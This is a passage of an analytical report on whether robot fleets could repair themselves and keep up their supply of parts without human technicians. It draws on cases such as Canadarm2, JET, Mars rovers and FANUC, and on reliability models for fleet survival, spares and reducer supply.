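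*Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) includes a photo caption that mentions "a humanoid robot engineer from GMO on board". This almost certainly means a human engineer who works on humanoid robots, though it could be misread as a robot that does the repairs. *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs* (Euronews, 2026) lists engineers and replacement humanoids separately.

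When robots broke down in the past, GMO had to send them away for repair, and their work stopped. It therefore began bringing a replacement, so the customer may have a working robot again within hours even if the broken one spends weeks in the laboratory. A data center could do the same by keeping a few spare robots on site, which would also remove the need to deliver them by van.

The service is still very small. GMO has one van, which serves only its own humanoids, and decides case by case whether to send it. The robots come from outside makers, and GMO AI & Robotics (2026) announced in June that it had become an authorized distributor for one of them, China's Unitree. According to Nation Thailand's *GMO opens Tokyo humanoid robot lab to drive physical AI adoption* (2026), the Shibuya laboratory is meant to eventually house 100 humanoids and 100 engineers. Those figures don't show how many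 people it takes to maintain a humanoid, because the laboratory also tests robots on new tasks and lends them to other companies.

### FANUC's unattended factories

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robot arms and factory controls, has come closest to running a factory where robots make copies of themselves. In the early 1980s, at its site near Mount Fuji, robots fed metal parts to machine tools through the night, almost unattended, and people assembled the products by day. By 2003, according to the magazine Business 2.0, FANUC's robots were building about 50 new robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. A FANUC vice president told the magazine that the company turned off the lights, heating and air conditioning.

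At that rate, one unattended month would produce 1,500 robots. The figures are more than 20 years old, and "up to 30 days" is a maximum rather than an average. They also describe only production. People design the robots, arrange the supply of castings, bearings and electronics, and repair the machines. People also still do some of the assembly, including wiring, because robots have had difficulty installing flexible cables.

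A factory can run for a month without people if its machines rarely break down in that time. Ten arms with an assumed MTBF of 20,000 hours, about the best in the paint-shop record, would have a 70% chance of running for 30 days (720 hours) without a failure. A hundred such arms would have less than a 3% chance, with three or four failures expected. A larger factory therefore needs enough spare capacity to keep working when machines stop, until technicians repair them on their next visit.

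FANUC uses robots to assemble robots, including the precise joints that are difficult for a repair robot to open. But assembly on a production line is easier than repair because every part arrives new, clean and in a known position, and each machine repeats the same few steps thousands of times. A returned arm may have a stripped screw or a fault that nobody has identified yet. Discarding broken modules and having a factory like FANUC's build new ones could avoid much of that difficulty, if the parts were affordable.

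### Canadarm2 and Dextre

The International Space Station has two large Canadian robots that can work on each other. Canadarm2 is a 17-meter arm with seven joints and a gripper at each end. Dextre, which arrived in 2008, has two smaller arms and often works from the end of Canadarm2. Controllers on the ground operate both, so repairs by Dextre can spare astronauts a spacewalk.

Dextre made its best-known repair to the robots themselves in 2014. A camera near Canadarm2's elbow was producing hazy pictures, so Dextre replaced it with a good one and moved the hazy camera to the robots' mobile base, where its pictures mattered less. This was a real module exchange between robots, but people on the ground planned and commanded the work, and a camera is much easier to replace than a joint.

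Astronauts have done the heavier repairs. They replaced wrist joints in 2002 and 2026, and the grippers at the two ends of the arm in October 2017 and January 2018. The gripper replaced in 2017 had latches that stalled. All four replacement parts had come from Earth.

In February 2018, astronauts brought the stalled gripper inside so that it could be refurbished on Earth and sent back as a spare. They stored the other old gripper, which still worked, outside the station as a backup. Modules are thus exchanged in orbit, while workshops on the ground repair their components.

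The two robots also depend on each other. If Canadarm2 fails while Dextre is attached to it, Dextre may be stranded or unable to reach the fault. Two robots meant to repair each other therefore need a way for the working one to reach the broken one.

### Remote handling at JET and ITER

Fusion experiments have the same problem in a confined space. JET, a European experiment in England that ran from 1983 to 2023, fused deuterium with tritium in some of its campaigns, which made the inside of its doughnut-shaped vessel radioactive. In 1998, after one such campaign, operators replaced the divertor, the part at the bottom of the vessel that takes the exhaust, without sending anyone inside. They used MASCOT, a two-armed machine at the end of a long jointed boom. An operator in a control room moved a matching pair of arms and felt the forces on MASCOT's arms.

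A boom that jams inside the vessel blocks the way in and stops all other work, so engineers have to design such machines for recovery and plan how to get a failed manipulator out before they send it in. Once it is out, technicians can service it by hand, with protection against contamination. MASCOT still needed people to maintain it, even though it spared them from working inside the vessel.

ITER, the much larger fusion experiment under construction in France, will depend even more on remote machines. They will have to handle 54 divertor cassettes weighing about ten tonnes each, and blanket modules, which line the vessel, weighing up to 4.6 tonnes. Large containers called casks will carry parts and machines between the vessel and the hot cell, a shielded building for work on radioactive equipment. The casks have no heavy shielding, so if one breaks down in a corridor with a radioactive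 load, a technician can't simply walk up and repair it.

ITER's engineers plan for a failed machine in steps. The first is to let it finish its movement or withdraw, for example with a backup motor or a second control channel. If that fails, another machine has to release it or tow it away. The repair begins only after that, in the hot cell, and may start with removing radioactive dust. ITER's plans haven't been tested on a radioactive machine yet, so JET provides stronger evidence. But the same order makes sense for any fleet, because a broken robot in a narrow aisle between server racks can keep the others from working.

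Robots also need to be designed for rescue. A robot needs brakes that another robot can release, places where it can be gripped or towed, and joints that can be moved without their own motors. These features don't make the robot fail less often, so a designer who looks only at mean time between failures (MTBF) would have no reason to include them.

### Rovers that nobody repairs

Nobody replaces parts on NASA's Mars rovers, so engineers test the hardware for years, duplicate some of the most important electronics, and find ways to keep the rovers working when parts fail. Opportunity landed in January 2004 for a planned mission of 90 Martian days and worked until June 2018, when a dust storm cut off its solar power.

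Its twin, Spirit, lost the use of its right front wheel in 2006. Its drivers had it drive backwards, dragging the dead wheel, and it explored for three more years before getting stuck in sand. In December 2016, the motorized mechanism that pushed forward the drill on Curiosity, which had landed in 2012, stopped working. Engineers on Earth worked out how to push the drill with the whole robotic arm instead, and the rover drilled again in May 2018. Neither fix used a spare part, but people had to work out both, and the second took 17 months.

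The rovers lasted partly because they worked slowly. Opportunity drove about 45 kilometers in more than 14 years, an average of less than 9 meters a day. A warehouse robot covers that daily distance in seconds. The illustrative robots, which run for 6,000 hours a year, would wear their gears and bearings far more over the same 14 years.

Curiosity's mission cost about $2.5 billion, so saving its drill was worth a year of engineers' time. One robot in a fleet of 200 wouldn't justify that much work on its own, but a fleet can share a solution. If AI systems found a way for one robot to work with a weak wrist, every robot of the same model could use it the next day.

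### How far these cases apply to a data center

Canadarm2's record is a rare check on the assumed failure rates. The arm has seven joints and has needed two joint replacements in 25 years, or one per 87 joint-years. By comparison, a joint in the illustrative fleet fails after a little more than three years. For the whole set of joints, Canadarm2's rate is one replacement every 12.5 years, close to Turyshev's assumption of one failure in ten years for an orbital joint set. This match is only weak support for his figure, because two failures are too few to establish a rate and Canadarm2 moves slowly and is idle much of the time, while Turyshev's robots work about 3,500 hours a year.

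The difference in numbers matters even more for how repairs are organized. The station's four large exchanges were spread over 24 years, and teams on the ground could study each one beforehand. The illustrative fleet would have four joint failures in little more than a day. Its operators couldn't convene engineers for each one, so diagnosis and repair would have to become routine, as they are for Amazon's technicians.

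Apart from the rovers, all of these machines also get replacement parts from outside. Factories on Earth supply the station, industrial suppliers make the replacements for JET and ITER, and even FANUC's factories need deliveries. The rovers get no replacement parts, so they run only until something essential fails. None of these cases therefore tests whether machines could maintain both themselves and their supply of parts.

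In other ways, a data center would be much easier, because it has a flat floor, good lighting and no radiation or vacuum, and a working robot is always nearby. Its operator could also choose a robot with joints designed for robots to replace, whereas Canadarm2's joints were designed in the 1990s for astronauts to replace. Canadarm2's need for astronauts in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a modern robot couldn't replace a joint on Earth. The Shreveport technicians are stronger evidence, because they work on a flat floor with modern robots, and Amazon still employs more than 160 of them even though it has more reason than most companies to automate their jobs.

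## When a fleet can repair robots faster than it loses them

Suppose the illustrative fleet of 200 robots had plenty of parts but no technicians. Each time a robot failed, either the others would repair it or the fleet would lose it for good. How long would the fleet last?

### A model of fleet survival

The following model is this text's own calculation, not a published result. It has four inputs:

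- m is the MTBF of a whole robot, in operating hours.
- w is the number of robot-hours of work that one repair takes.
- c is the repair coverage, the share of failures that the fleet can fix without human help, given parts.
- H is the number of hours each robot operates in a year.

A robot fails once every m hours on average, and the fleet spends w hours on each failure it can fix. Repairs therefore take up this share of the fleet's working time:

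Repair share = c·w/m

Each robot fails H/m times a year, and the fleet can't fix a share 1 − c of those failures. It loses robots at a yearly rate of

Loss rate = (1 − c)·H/m

If the rate stays constant, the fleet shrinks by the same percentage every year, and the time it takes to lose half its robots is

Half-life = ln 2 / loss rate

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With its assumed joint life, the illustrative robot has an m of 1,000 hours and fails six times a year. If the fleet can fix 95% of failures, the loss rate is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 a year and the half-life is 0.693 / 0.3 = 2.3 years. Of the 200 robots, 148 would be left after one year and 45 after five.

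The table uses H = 6,000 and assumes that a repair takes 10 robot-hours, for example two robots working for five hours each.

| MTBF (hours) | Repair coverage | Loss rate per year | Half-life | Working time spent on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 | 6 weeks | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 1.2 years | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 2.3 years | 0.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 11.6 years | 0.99% |
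| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 4.6 years | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 years | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.8 years | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 116 years | 0.02% |

A loss rate of 6 a year means that the average robot lasts a sixth of a year, or two months.

### Why the last few percent matter most

Without new robots, any fleet with coverage below 100% eventually runs out of robots, even if it repairs them faster than it loses them. At 95% coverage, the fleet repairs 19 robots for every one it loses and still shrinks by half in 2.3 years.

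Repair labor is a much smaller problem. The 1,140 repairs a year would take 11,400 robot-hours, about what two of the fleet's 200 robots work in that time. Even at the 53 hours per joint failure that Shreveport's staffing would allow, repairs would take 5% of the fleet's time. Labor becomes the limit only when the time between failures is nearly as short as the time a repair takes. At the 8-hour MTBF that Carlson and Murphy recorded in 2003, ten-hour repairs at 95% coverage would take more hours than the fleet can work.

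Making repairs twice as fast would free one robot for other work but leave the half-life unchanged. Raising coverage from 95% to 99% would make the fleet last five times as long. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore work on the rare, awkward faults, such as a bent frame, a seized screw or a broken cable deep in the torso, before speeding up repairs of common ones.

Rare faults also make coverage hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that coverage exceeds 99% would take about 300 consecutive failures, all successfully repaired. The illustrative fleet would have that many failures in three months. A fleet of the same size with an MTBF of 50,000 hours would have 24 a year, so it would need more than 12 years.

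The half-life is too optimistic if the workload stays the same while the fleet shrinks. *Planning to fail*, a paper by Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu on assigning tasks to robot teams, points out that when one robot fails, the others take over its tasks and become more likely to fail too. If the illustrative fleet always had to do 1.2 million hours of work a year, it would lose 60 robots a year at 95% coverage. Soon after the first year, the remaining 137 would have to work around the clock, with no time to charge.

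### Reliability in place of repair skill

The half-life depends on m and c only through m/(1 − c), the average number of hours between failures that the fleet can't fix. This average is 50,000 hours if m is 1,000 hours and coverage is 98%, or if m is 50,000 hours and the fleet makes no repairs. Robots that rarely break can therefore last as long as robots that break often but are good at repairing each other. NASA's Mars rovers are an extreme example of relying on durability rather than repair.

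The fleet with the lower MTBF has 50 times as many failures and needs roughly 50 times as many replacement parts. But the other fleet needs robots that nobody has shown to exist, since even the best arms in the paint-shop record averaged about 21,000 hours between failures. An MTBF of 10,000 hours with 80% coverage also gives 50,000 hours and looks more achievable, since a fleet might reach 80% by exchanging a few kinds of modules.

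In the model, multiplying the MTBF by ten has the same effect as raising repair coverage from zero to 90%. *Planning to Fail* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) compared the same two strategies by simulating a planetary mission. A team that could repair itself with spare modules was more likely to finish than one that couldn't, even when the second team's components were ten times as reliable.

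### When no repairer is left

The model assumes that a working robot is always available to do the repair, which may not be true in a small team. Suppose two robots can each repair any fault in the other in 10 operating hours. Each time one fails, there is about a 1% chance that the other fails before it finishes the repair. With 12 failures a year between them, the pair would last about 8.6 years on average before both were broken. If repairs took 100 hours, it would last only 1.1 years.

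A third robot doesn't necessarily help. If every repair takes two robots, one to hold the forearm and one to turn the screws, a team of three fails as soon as two are broken. With 10-hour repairs, it would last about 2.9 years, a third as long as a pair in which either robot can repair the other alone. A fleet of 200 has the same weakness if only two of its robots, or two special workstations, can do an essential kind of repair.

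Bererton and Khosla (2001) of Carnegie Mellon University, in *Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities*, built a robot that could replace the modules of a similar robot on a test bed while a person operated it remotely. They proposed that largely self-sufficient robot colonies would one day work on distant planets. Bererton and Khosla (2002), in *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, extended standard reliability theory to compare the productivity of robot teams that can and can't repair themselves. They wanted to test the intuition that repairable robots are better before anyone spent millions of dollars relying on it, and they also found situations in which repair was unlikely to be worthwhile.

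Their analysis favored repair because it assumed, according to *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005), that repairs take no time and put no wear on the repairer. All the parts came from dead robots. Stancliff and colleagues dropped these assumptions and also considered cost.

In their example, two robots on Mars drive together for six days, six hours a day, and both must be working at the end. The required probability of success is 0.99999. Each robot has a propulsion module with a mean life of 50,000 hours, a computing and power module with 40,000 hours, and a manipulation module with 30,000 hours. They compared four options:

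| Team | Probability of success | Failed missions per million |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots, no repair | 0.99676 | 3,240 |
| Two robots, no repair, far more reliable modules | 0.99999 | 10 |
| Three robots, no repair, two needed at the end | 0.999992 | 8 |
| Two robots that can repair each other, one spare module | 0.999994 | 6 |

The second option would require propulsion and computing modules with a mean life of 13.8 million hours, roughly 300 times the assumed values, and the paper rightly dismisses it. The last option includes the risk that one of the repairer's own modules fails during the repair, which uses its propulsion and computing for three hours and its manipulator for two.

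The repairable team's lead over three robots is too small to show that repair is better, because it depends on what Stancliff and colleagues acknowledge is a convenient assumption, that one spare can replace any of the three kinds of module. A real team would have to carry one spare of each kind, which would make it more reliable but also heavier. Stancliff and colleagues argue for repair mainly because of transport costs. They estimate that sending another robot to Mars would cost about $100 million and that the ability to repair would add 25% to development costs.

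This argument is weak for a data center, which can have a spare robot delivered by truck. The mission also involves only 36 hours of driving per robot, and over a period that short, one spare robot is nearly as good as the ability to repair. Over several years it isn't, because the illustrative robots have a half-life of six weeks without repair.

Two later papers from the group favor cheaper, less reliable hardware. In *Mission Reliability Estimation for Multirobot Team Design* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2006), four robots were more likely to complete some short missions than two robots that were each ten times as reliable. The 2006 journal version of *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* found that less reliable components with spares could significantly reduce a mission's cost.

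### Shi and Veres on self-maintaining robots

*Concepts of Self-maintaining Robots and Their Design* (Shi and Veres, 2021) proposes a definition of a robot team that can maintain itself. Shi and Veres had nuclear waste sites in mind, where contaminated robots can't easily leave for maintenance. A team is self-maintaining at robustness level k if, starting from full working order, it can identify and replace all failed modules as long as no more than k fail at the same time. A level-2 team could handle a dead battery and a broken wheel together, but perhaps not a third fault at the same time.

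This standard is so strict that a team that can fix 95% of faults doesn't reach even level 1, because there are some faults it can't fix even when they occur alone. The definition also suits small teams better than large ones. If each repair in the illustrative fleet takes a day, all 200 robots work only about 4% of the time, and the fleet would need level 10 to handle its simultaneous failures 99.9% of the time. Repair coverage is a more useful measure for a fleet of that size.

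Shi and Veres recommend keeping spares in cold standby, stored unused until a module fails. They assume that a stored spare can't fail, although batteries and grease age in storage. They also account for imperfect switching by including a switching probability p, the chance that the robots detect a failure and succeed in fitting the spare.

For a module with a constant failure rate λ, the time to failure has the probability density λe^(−λt) and a mean of 1/λ. Shi and Veres print the density as e^(−λt)/λ, which is a mistake, because the total probability would not be 1. Their formula for the chance that a robot still has a working module of that type at time t is

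R(t) = e^(−λt) × [1 + p × Σ (λt)^k / k!], with k running from 1 to n − 1

Here e^(−λt)(λt)^k/k! is the chance of exactly k failures by time t, and n is the number of modules of that type, including the one in use. Shi and Veres describe n as the number of spares, which would leave one spare out of the sum. Zio and Gholinezhad (2023), in *Redundancy Allocation of Components with Time-Dependent Failure Rates*, give the same kind of formula and correctly include the module in use in n.

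The formula has a more serious problem for robots. It multiplies by p only once, whether the robots have replaced the module once or ten times. Shi and Veres build on Coit's *Cold-standby redundancy optimization for nonrepairable systems* (2001), which allowed for imperfect switching in machines. If one switch brings in every spare, a single factor makes sense, because the switch only has to survive until it is last needed. Zio and Gholinezhad derive the formula in that setting as a lower limit on the true reliability, and Niaki and Yaghoubi (2021), in *Exact Equations for The Reliability and Mean Time to Failure*, also describe Coit's result as a lower bound. But every robot repair is a new chance to misdiagnose a fault or strip a screw. If each exchange succeeds with probability p, then k exchanges all succeed with probability p^k, and the formula becomes

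R(t) = e^(−λt) × Σ (pλt)^k / k!, with k running from 0 to n − 1

Suppose a module is expected to fail twice during a mission, the robot has four spares, and p is 0.9. If switching always worked, the robot would have a 95% chance of ending the mission with a working module. The chance falls to 87% if p is applied once, and to 79% if it is applied to each exchange.

The gap widens with time. If spares never ran out, the single-factor formula would never fall below p, implying that 90% of the robots would last forever. The corrected formula would become e^(−(1−p)λt), the same exponential decline as in the fleet survival model, with the switching probability in place of repair coverage. Kim and Kim (2017), in *Reliability–redundancy allocation problem considering optimal redundancy strategy using parallel genetic algorithm*, also found that the usual approximation for imperfect switching was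 inaccurate enough to change which design an engineer would choose.

A switch that wears out can waste most of the spares. Niaki and Yaghoubi calculated how long a system would last if each unit lasted 1,000 hours and the switch became more likely to fail with each use. Twenty units would last 20,000 hours with a perfect switch, but only about 6,320 with the imperfect one. Doubling the number of units from 10 to 20 adds only about 2,000 hours. A fleet with a single repair station that nobody can repair would have the same problem.

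Shi and Veres also used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the cheapest reliable combinations of spares in an example with six robots. The best combinations had a reliability close to 1 after 60 months and above 0.9 after 120 months. The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rates, which correspond to mean lives of about 10 to 70 years per module. A robot with the most reliable module of each of the six kinds would fail about once every 3.7 years, while the illustrative robot fails every two months. The example gives no value for the switching probability. It shows how to allocate spares, but it is not evidence that real robots could last ten years this way.

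### Faults that all the robots share

Most of these calculations treat failures as independent. Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory* that this means one component's failure has no influence on the others, which is not always realistic. In a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw disables several machines at once.

A bad firmware update is the most obvious example. Suppose all 200 robots install an update that stops their joint controllers from starting. Any working robot could fix the fault by plugging in a cable and restoring the old software, so the fault would count as 100% covered, but the fleet couldn't repair any robots because none could move.

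Adding robots doesn't reduce the risk of an event that stops every robot for good. If such an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the fleet has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, whether it has 20 robots or 2,000. With 99% coverage and only independent failures, the illustrative fleet would still have about 110 robots after ten years, so the 18% chance of losing all of them would be a greater danger than ordinary breakdowns.

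Staged updates are an inexpensive defense against bad software. If ten robots install the new software a week before the rest, a bad update stops only those ten and leaves 190 to restore them. The operator could also keep a few robots switched off with older software installed. Charging stations, networks and hoists need backups too. Shi and Veres suggest that robots could communicate by sound, light or vibration if their Wi-Fi fails.

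A design flaw is harder to catch because it may take months to appear. If a grease hardens after 5,000 operating hours, robots that all started on the same day will begin to seize up at nearly the same time, after about ten months. In a fleet of mixed ages, the oldest robots fail first, which gives some warning before the others fail.

Using two different models of robot would offer more protection, but it would also require more types of parts. Shi and Veres prefer teams of similar robots because they can share spares and need fewer repair skills. One compromise would be to use the same connectors, screws and module shapes throughout, but buy the motors and controllers inside the modules from two suppliers.

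### Hidden faults and harmful repairs

A robot can't repair a fault that nobody has noticed. *Active Redundant Systems*, a manual from the software maker PTC, warns that even a slight chance of a dormant fault, one that stays hidden until the backup fails too, considerably shortens the life of a pair of machines. The two illustrative robots that repair each other last 8.6 years on average if they notice every failure, 4.4 years if they miss one in 100, and 1.6 years if they miss one in 20.

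Repair robots are especially prone to unnoticed faults because they may stand idle for much of the day. A robot with a failed wrist motor can seem fine until it tries to pick up a screwdriver. Shi and Veres suggest that each robot broadcast a regular signal, so that others notice when it stops. This would reveal a robot that had shut down but not one with a bad wrist motor, so every joint also needs a daily test.

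Wrong diagnoses mostly waste time and parts. If one diagnosis in five is wrong, a successful repair takes 1.25 attempts on average. At 95% coverage, the illustrative fleet would make 285 extra attempts a year, and the share of its time spent on repairs would rise from 0.95% to 1.2%. The half-life would stay the same as long as the failed attempts did no harm.

Repairs that damage the robot are worse. Suppose 1% of otherwise successful repairs permanently ruin the robot, for instance by cracking the frame around a screw hole. With 95% coverage, the half-life falls from 2.3 to 1.9 years. With 99% coverage, it falls from 11.6 to 5.8 years, because botched repairs then destroy about as many robots as unfixable faults do. Once a fleet can repair nearly every fault, making repairs gentler helps more than being able to fix one more kind of fault.

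### Aging

The model's constant failure rate also leaves out aging. Replacing joints resets their age, but the frame, wiring and screw threads keep aging. Zio and Gholinezhad found that letting failure rates change over time can significantly alter the best choice of spares.

If robots last 50,000 hours on average without repairs and fail at a constant rate, 70% would still work after three years and 17% after 15 years. If they wear out instead, with the same average life and the Weibull shape of 3 assumed earlier for worn joints, 97% would still work after three years but fewer than 2% after 15.

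In *Optimal preventive switching of components*, Finkelstein (2021) works out when to switch from an aging component to its spare, given that a sudden failure can do harm that a planned switch avoids. For example, a robot due for a new knee can walk to the workshop, but one whose knee gives way may fall and break an arm.

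## Where spare parts and replacement robots come from

The survival calculations assumed that the fleet never ran out of parts. Under the earlier assumptions, the illustrative fleet uses 1,200 actuators and about 220 battery packs a year. An operator can take these parts from a stockpile, salvage them from dead robots, or get new ones from a factory. Stockpiles and salvage eventually run out, so only new production can keep a fleet going indefinitely.

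### How large a stock has to be

The fleet won't have exactly 1,200 joint failures every year. If failures are independent and come at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For a period that averages μ failures, the chance that s spares are enough is

P(enough) = e^(−μ) × Σ μ^k / k!, with k running from 0 to s

The formula adds up the chances of each number of failures from zero to s. In *Limitations of Reliability for Long-Endurance Human Spaceflight*, Owens and de Weck call this sum the probability of sufficiency and use it to plan spares for flights to Mars.

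If the fleet's workshop burns out three hoist motors in an average year, three spares would be enough in only 65% of years, six in 97% and eight in 99.6%. The fleet's joints need a proportionally smaller margin because random variation largely averages out across 4,000 of them. Actuator replacements typically vary by √1,200, or about 35, around an average of 1,200 a year, so 1,257 actuators would be enough in 95% of years and 1,281 in 99%.

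That assumes any spare fits any joint. If each of a robot's 20 joints needs its own type of actuator, the fleet uses an average of 60 of each type a year and needs about 83 of each for a 95% chance that no type runs out. The total is 1,660, which is 460 more than average use, compared with a margin of 57 when all the actuators are interchangeable. With three types in equal numbers, the margin would be about 130. Using fewer types of actuator therefore reduces both the stock of spares and the number of repair skills needed.

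The Poisson model accounts for random variation in failures, but not for error in the estimated failure rate. If the joints actually lasted 15,000 hours, the fleet would use 1,600 a year, and a stock of 1,281 would run out in less than ten months. Since humanoid makers don't publish failure rates, a wrong estimate is more likely to exhaust the stock than a run of bad luck.

The number of spares a fleet needs also depends on how long they have to last. Owens and de Weck distinguish a mission's duration from its endurance, the time it must function without resupply. People have lived on the International Space Station for decades, but supplies arrive about every three months. With monthly deliveries, the illustrative fleet would need 124 actuators in stock for a 99% chance of lasting until the next delivery. For the same chance of lasting ten years without deliveries, it would need about 12,250.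 If a workshop could restore 80% of the broken actuators, the fleet would need about 2,500 for the ten years, plus bearings, gears and seals for the repairs.

More reliable actuators would also reduce the stock of spares, but reliability improves slowly. Owens and de Weck describe a common rule in which mean time between failures (MTBF) rises with a power of total test time, as engineers find and correct faults. With a typical exponent of 0.34, doubling the MTBF takes nearly eight times as much testing. Carrying a spare is often easier. If the crew on an 1,100-day flight to Mars must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being left without a working part, that part needs an MTBF of more than 3,000 years without a spare and about 66 years with one.

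### Spares that age on the shelf

Batteries limit a stockpile more than any other part. The packs assumed earlier lose 2% of their capacity a year from age alone, and the owner retires them at 80%. A pack that spends five years on the shelf loses 10%, half of the loss allowed before retirement, so it lasts only half as long in a robot as a new one.

Running the 200 robots for five years would therefore take about 1,520 stored packs, compared with 1,100 fresh ones. Nine years would take about 5,100 instead of 2,000. No stockpile, however large, would last ten years, because by then every pack on the shelf would be down to 80% capacity. Cool storage at partial charge would slow the loss, and the operator could keep using weaker packs and charge them more often.

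Complete actuators are stored with grease inside them, and grease ages. Harmonic Drive sets a five-year storage limit for grease in sealed containers. An old spare may therefore need to be opened and regreased before use, which is component repair. Its rubber seals also harden with age, so it may leak soon after a robot installs it.

Dry, protected metal parts keep much longer. An operator planning for decades would do better to store bare gears and bearings and get fresh grease and seals, but it would need a workshop that can assemble actuators.

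### Salvage

A robot that stops because of one bad joint still has 19 good ones. Suppose the illustrative fleet has no spares, every joint fits every position, and salvage always works. Each working robot uses up six of its 20 joints a year, so the fleet loses joints at a constant rate of 30% a year. By the formula in the survival model, the fleet would shrink by half in 2.3 years, compared with six weeks without repairs.

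Salvage works this well only when the parts are interchangeable and wear out at similar rates. Suppose a wrist can be replaced only by another wrist, and wrists fail three times as often as assumed. After about nine months, half the robots would have no working wrist, although most of their elbows and shoulders would still work. The part that fails most often runs out first and limits the number of working robots. If parts wear out with age, the second robot also gets less life from a salvaged part than the first did.

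Armed forces call this practice cannibalization and use it often. The US Navy and Air Force reported about 850,000 cases in fiscal years 1996 to 2000, which took 5.3 million extra maintenance hours, according to *Military Aircraft*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). That is about six hours per case, though GAO warned that the Navy's figures were incomplete.

The extra hours arise because mechanics must remove a good part from one aircraft before installing it in another. GAO's *Army Inventory* adds that the practice hides shortages of parts. A robot fleet could have the same problem if its managers counted working robots and ignored the growing number of stripped ones. Task & Purpose reported that mechanics have more recently taken parts from other submarines to fix the Navy's Virginia-class boats while waiting for manufacturers to send spares.

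Russia's airlines show what happens when a large fleet loses its normal supply of parts. In February 2022, Russia had 1,290 civilian aircraft in use, 70% of them foreign-made, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Western sanctions then banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia. By July 2026, 19.3% of the 673 aircraft at its eleven largest airlines were grounded for lack of Western parts, tools and instruments, according to CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026), which cites the newspaper Kommersant.

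The airline S7 had grounded 32% of its 104 jets, or about 33. Jetsetter Guide's *Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet* reports that about 32 of S7's Airbus A320neo-family jets had engine problems and parts shortages. Problems with one kind of component, the engine, therefore seem to account for nearly all of the airline's grounded jets.

Four fifths of the aircraft were still available after four years, but the airlines weren't relying on stock and salvage alone. China shipped at least $961 million worth of aircraft parts to Russia between March 2022 and February 2026, according to JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*. Airlines were also bringing 12 mothballed planes back into service in 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite*. A fleet completely cut off from outside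 supply would probably have done much worse.

### New production and the shortage of reducers

New parts are easy to find for a single fleet. The world makes about 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal and 12 million strain wave reducers a year, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organization Epoch AI. The illustrative fleet's 1,200 replacements are less than 0.01% of that total.

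The limits appear when robots become common. Denain and Rivière divided the world's output of each component by the number that one humanoid needs. They assumed that robot makers get the entire supply, so the results are upper limits.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (6 per robot) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (4 per robot) | 500,000 |
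| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors; high-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 each |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | about 4,500,000 |

Reducers would thus cap production at about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output of 16,000. Bearings and batteries are plentiful by comparison. Factories make tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If 10 million humanoids each used up a 2-kilowatt-hour pack every year, they would take 1% of that battery output.

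These limits allow for building robots but not for maintaining them. Suppose 10 million humanoids are at work, each with ten planetary and cycloidal reducers that last five years. They would need

10 million × 10 / 5 = 20 million replacement reducers a year

The world now makes 5 million of these two types. Even if all of them were used as spares rather than in new robots, that output could maintain only 2.5 million humanoids. A five-year joint life is also generous, since it equals 30,000 hours at 6,000 hours a year. With the illustrative joint life of 20,000 hours, demand would be 30 million.

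But reducer production will grow beyond 5 million. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 reasonable minimums, and a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand for robots surges. Making reducers requires accuracy in micrometers, rather than the nanometers of chipmaking, and no clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily.

A fourfold increase in production would give 20 million reducers of the two types a year, just enough for the replacements. A tenfold increase would give 50 million, leaving 30 million after replacements for 3 million new humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that hand designs like that of Tesla's current Optimus, which has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, could at least triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

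Building 10 million humanoids in five years would also take 20 million of these reducers a year, which is another reason not to treat the 20 million as a barrier. The same factories could then supply the fleet's maintenance, but the fleet would stop growing unless the factories expanded again.

Repairing components would also help, since a new bearing could save many worn strain wave reducers. But these reducers need a thin, flexible bearing, which the world's enormous output of ordinary bearings wouldn't necessarily supply.

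### Chips, magnets and lubricants

A factory that could make every gear, bearing and motor winding still couldn't make a complete actuator, because the motor controller and position sensor need chips. The robot's cameras and main computer also need chips, so making all of a robot's parts depends on chip production. Chip factories, in turn, use pumps, valves and wafer-handling robots, which need bearings and motors, so neither industry can run for long without the other's products.

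A stockpile can loosen this connection, since chips are light and keep well in dry storage. Assuming each actuator holds ten one-gram chips, ten years of replacement actuators for the illustrative fleet would need 120,000 chips, or 120 kilograms. A workshop could also move a working circuit board from a worn actuator to a new one. Either method could keep robots running for years after chip production stopped, but not indefinitely, so neither would meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI.

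Most compact robot motors use strong permanent magnets containing neodymium, and China makes most of the world's supply of these magnets. They rarely wear out, although overheating can weaken them, so dead motors are a good source of used ones. Making new magnets requires mining the metals and separating them in chemical plants.

Lubricants are far easier to make than chips but harder to store. Assuming each joint is greased once a year with 20 grams, the fleet's 4,000 joints would use only 80 kilograms a year. But with a five-year storage limit, someone has to keep running a chemical plant to make the oil and additives.

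### NASA's self-replicating factory

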